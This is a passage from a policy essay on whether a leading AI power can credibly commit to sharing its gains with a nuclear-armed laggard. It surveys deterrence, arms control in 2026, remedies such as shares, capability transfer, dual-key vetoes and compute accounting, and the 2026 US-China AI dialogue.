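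Pimpale makes an economic argument for the same conclusion. He thinks arsenals have been safe because destroying one would cost too much, and that AI could lower that cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million. If the defence that stops it costs $10 million, a country can protect its deterrent by building more missiles, but if the defence costs only $100,000, building more is a losing strategy. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the $10 million defence down only to $1 million, the same as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

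Thirty years after his article on the commitment problem, Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to end this vulnerability. To disarm a country that has prepared its forces well, an attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and it could never rehearse the whole operation. Even a brilliant AI system could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no real data to work from. The defender can also make the attack harder, even without advanced AI. Turning a clever design into factories, weapons and trained crews takes time, which gives the defender a chance to respond. Fearon admits that his argument fails if one assumes AI could do anything, even control people's minds, but he thinks no sensible policy can start from that assumption.

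The leader would need to be nearly certain of success before attacking the laggard's warheads. If it believed an attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying all of them, it would still run a 5 percent risk of ruin, which is the most it should accept to avoid conceding a share worth 5 points out of 100. The horror of starting a nuclear war to save money is a further reason not to attack. But the leader can stop paying without attacking. It only has to believe that the laggard has become less willing or able to respond.

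That belief could be wrong. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they expect of AI, regardless of what it can actually do. A leader too confident in its defences might cancel the payments, then discover in the resulting crisis that the laggard could still strike its cities. A laggard too pessimistic about its deterrent might act early to save it when it was never in danger.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of an AI race often assume, only if it improved very rapidly and could undermine nuclear deterrents. If it improved gradually, rivals would have time to keep up or interfere. But a sudden loss of deterrence would be especially dangerous, because rivals who expected it would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. So if Aschenbrenner persuaded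 a laggard's government that its missiles would soon be useless, that government would put little value on a promise of later payments and might prefer to act at once.

Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) gives some support to both sides. He thinks AI is already making mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles, easier to track, but he also observes that technical advantages don't last long, because rivals copy them or find a counter. On this view, a laggard's leverage might dip and recover several times, and a leader that stopped paying during a dip could regret it.

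Fearon makes a strong case that arsenals would survive, mainly because an attacker would need near-perfect success and could not practise the attack. But a surviving arsenal protects the laggard's territory better than its income. Fearon notes that an advantage of thousands of warheads has not noticeably helped America make North Korea stop its weapons programme. A much smaller arsenal is unlikely to do better at making a richer country pay every year.

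### Arsenals and arms control in 2026

Several nuclear-armed governments are adding to their forces. Perry World House (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's international affairs centre, describes a year in which arms control weakened further. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February, and the two countries have not replaced it. In March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. In May a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. In July China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time. The United States is pursuing a large missile defence programme called Golden Dome.

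Daryl Kimball adds in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with weapons meant for regional wars. More warheads would help a country that is behind in AI keep its leverage for longer, while better missile defences would shorten that time.

The lack of treaties also makes it harder for the leader to reassure anyone. The laggard would greatly value a promise not to build systems that would make its missiles useless, and past treaties at least provided inspectors and procedures for checking such promises. But Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that included this promise. He argues that arms control has worked only where both sides accepted similar burdens, and that here only the laggard would gain.

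The United States once made a promise of this kind and later withdrew it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other. In 2001, with the Soviet Union gone and Russia much poorer, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave, as the treaty allowed. Fearon writes that worries about American defences appear to have contributed to Russia's development of nuclear weapons that can get around them. Russia kept its deterrent but had to pay for new weapons.

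Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so rules that governments agree on now would remain relevant for years. It still lists commitment problems among the obstacles. Kimball points to a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons, but says governments have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to it. He wants the major nuclear powers to start with a formal commitment. Such measures could make an accident less likely while the AI gap grows, but they would not entitle a laggard to any of the leader's income.

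### Ways to make a share hard to take back

The simplest remedy is payment in advance. In the example where the deal fails, the laggard can count on 20 later, so it needs 200 now, and the leader produces only 100. The leader could borrow the rest from investors and repay them out of later growth. Investors might trust the leader's promise even though the laggard cannot, because many of them would be the leader's own citizens and could vote out a government that defaulted. But lenders can supply only what exists today, so if AI is going to make the leader a hundred times richer, no loan could bring much of that wealth forward. Payment in advance therefore suits a modest demand. The laggard could also make another demand after being paid, since it would still have its missiles.

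Ownership stakes would grow in value with the gains. If the laggard held shares in the leader's AI companies, it would receive dividends along with the other shareholders. The leader would not have to approve a payment each year, and it could stop one only by singling the laggard out. But the companies would operate under the leader's laws. The leader could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves, or move the most valuable work to a new company in which the laggard had no stake. Even powerful countries have found such property hard to protect. British and French shareholders owned most of the Suez Canal Company when Egypt nationalised it in 1956. Their governments invaded but failed to recover it, though the shareholders later received compensation.

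A neutral trustee could hold the shares in a third country, and the leader's allies could hold some on the same terms. Seizing the laggard's shares would then frighten other investors. That may be enough to deter the leader from breaking its promise while it still needs foreign capital, but a leader that produced nearly all of the world's output would need very little.

A transfer of capability works differently, because it raises the laggard's later leverage. Chips, a working factory or trained engineers would remain after relations soured. If they allowed the laggard to secure 12 percent of later output instead of 2 percent, the failed deal in the example would become just possible. But they could also help the laggard build better weapons, and they would lose value as the leader's technology advanced. The leader would have to transfer enough to preserve the laggard's leverage without creating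 a new danger to itself.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses a mathematical model to study when a bargain over technology can last. Two rivals build up knowledge over many periods, and the timing of each discovery depends partly on luck. Some new technologies turn out to harm both sides. The first to reach "transformative" AI gains a large prize and the other suffers a loss. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology.

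Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail in two ways. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can work where instalments do not, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue.

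When the rewards for coming first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader that is far in front has little to fear. But when small advances in AI bring few benefits of their own, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind.

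Neither side needs perfect knowledge of what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager point out that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not turning it into a product, which means giving up some profit. They suggest that an agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. Their historical example is the civilian nuclear help promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About forty countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although alliances explain some of that restraint and critics argue that civilian help has sometimes spread weapons technology.

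The laggard in this model does not need nuclear weapons because it can threaten to race. Countries that cannot race, such as Russia and North Korea, would need another threat that stays believable for as long as the deal is meant to last. Nuclear missiles might work if the arsenals survive, but a threat to use them over a missed payment is much harder to believe than a threat to restart a research programme.

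North Korea's dealings with the United States show the value of being able to restart a nuclear programme. The reactors promised to North Korea under the Agreed Framework of 1994 fell years behind schedule. In late 2002, after accusing North Korea of having a secret uranium programme, the United States and its partners also stopped supplying fuel oil. North Korea had not dismantled its old reactor, so it could restart the reactor within months and still had something to trade in the 2007 fuel deal. Ukraine kept nothing comparable when it gave up the warheads it had inherited. Russia, one of the countries that had given Ukraine security assurances, seized Crimea in 2014.

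The leader could also build limits into its AI systems, for example by training them to refuse any order to cut off the laggard's share. If such systems ran the treasury and the armed forces, the promise might outlast the government that made it. But the leader would control the computers and could train a replacement without the limits. The laggard would also have to check the systems for hidden instructions, which would be difficult for engineers who were years behind.

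Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a method that might help with secret replacements. Inspectors would account for how a country had used most of its advanced computing power, so that too little remained unexplained for a large hidden project. He thinks this is feasible for the most advanced systems, because the best chips come from a concentrated industry, but says it would take years of research and negotiation. Chip accounting could reveal a second system large enough to matter, but it would not show whether the first one followed its rules.

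A vote in a joint project would be worth most if nobody could run the project without the laggard. The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1958 to 1963 are a rough precedent. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, and they could launch a missile only by using both. A joint AI project could likewise require approval from both governments before it trained a new system, and keep part of the necessary equipment on the laggard's territory. The leader would then need the laggard's consent, and the laggard could ask for money or access in return.

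The leader could get around such a veto by building a second project elsewhere, so the veto depends on the same inspections as limits on AI systems do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, are doubtful about such inspections because civilian and military AI look much alike, and checking which is which could expose commercial and military secrets. Britain and the United States were also close allies, whereas a hostile laggard with a veto might block a project out of spite or demand more each time the leader needed its consent.

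Of these remedies, a transfer of capability and a working veto come closest to solving the commitment problem, because the laggard keeps something it can use after the gap has grown. A leader would also be least willing to give these away. Cash and revocable access are much easier to obtain, but they depend on the leader's continued goodwill.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next meeting would take place by November. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),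 the governments will set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, but exchanging views does not oblige either country to share the benefits.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. This small transfer of knowledge would concern safety, where each country gains if the other is careful, and would do little to help China catch up.

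The incident channel is still vague. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to mention to each other.

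China has therefore gained a place to talk and the prospect of a warning. The announced terms give it no AI income, model access, vote, veto or right of inspection. Experts told VOA they did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former official on the American National Security Council, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. A gap of that size might suit the kind of technology-sharing bargain Stafford and Trager describe, but neither government has offered the restraint or the technology it would need.

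The summit's more tangible exchange was on trade. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts and a two-month extension of the two countries' trade truce. China had something to offer in return because it has a large market and exports that American firms need. Russia and North Korea have much less to trade with the United States, and the new dialogue does not include them.
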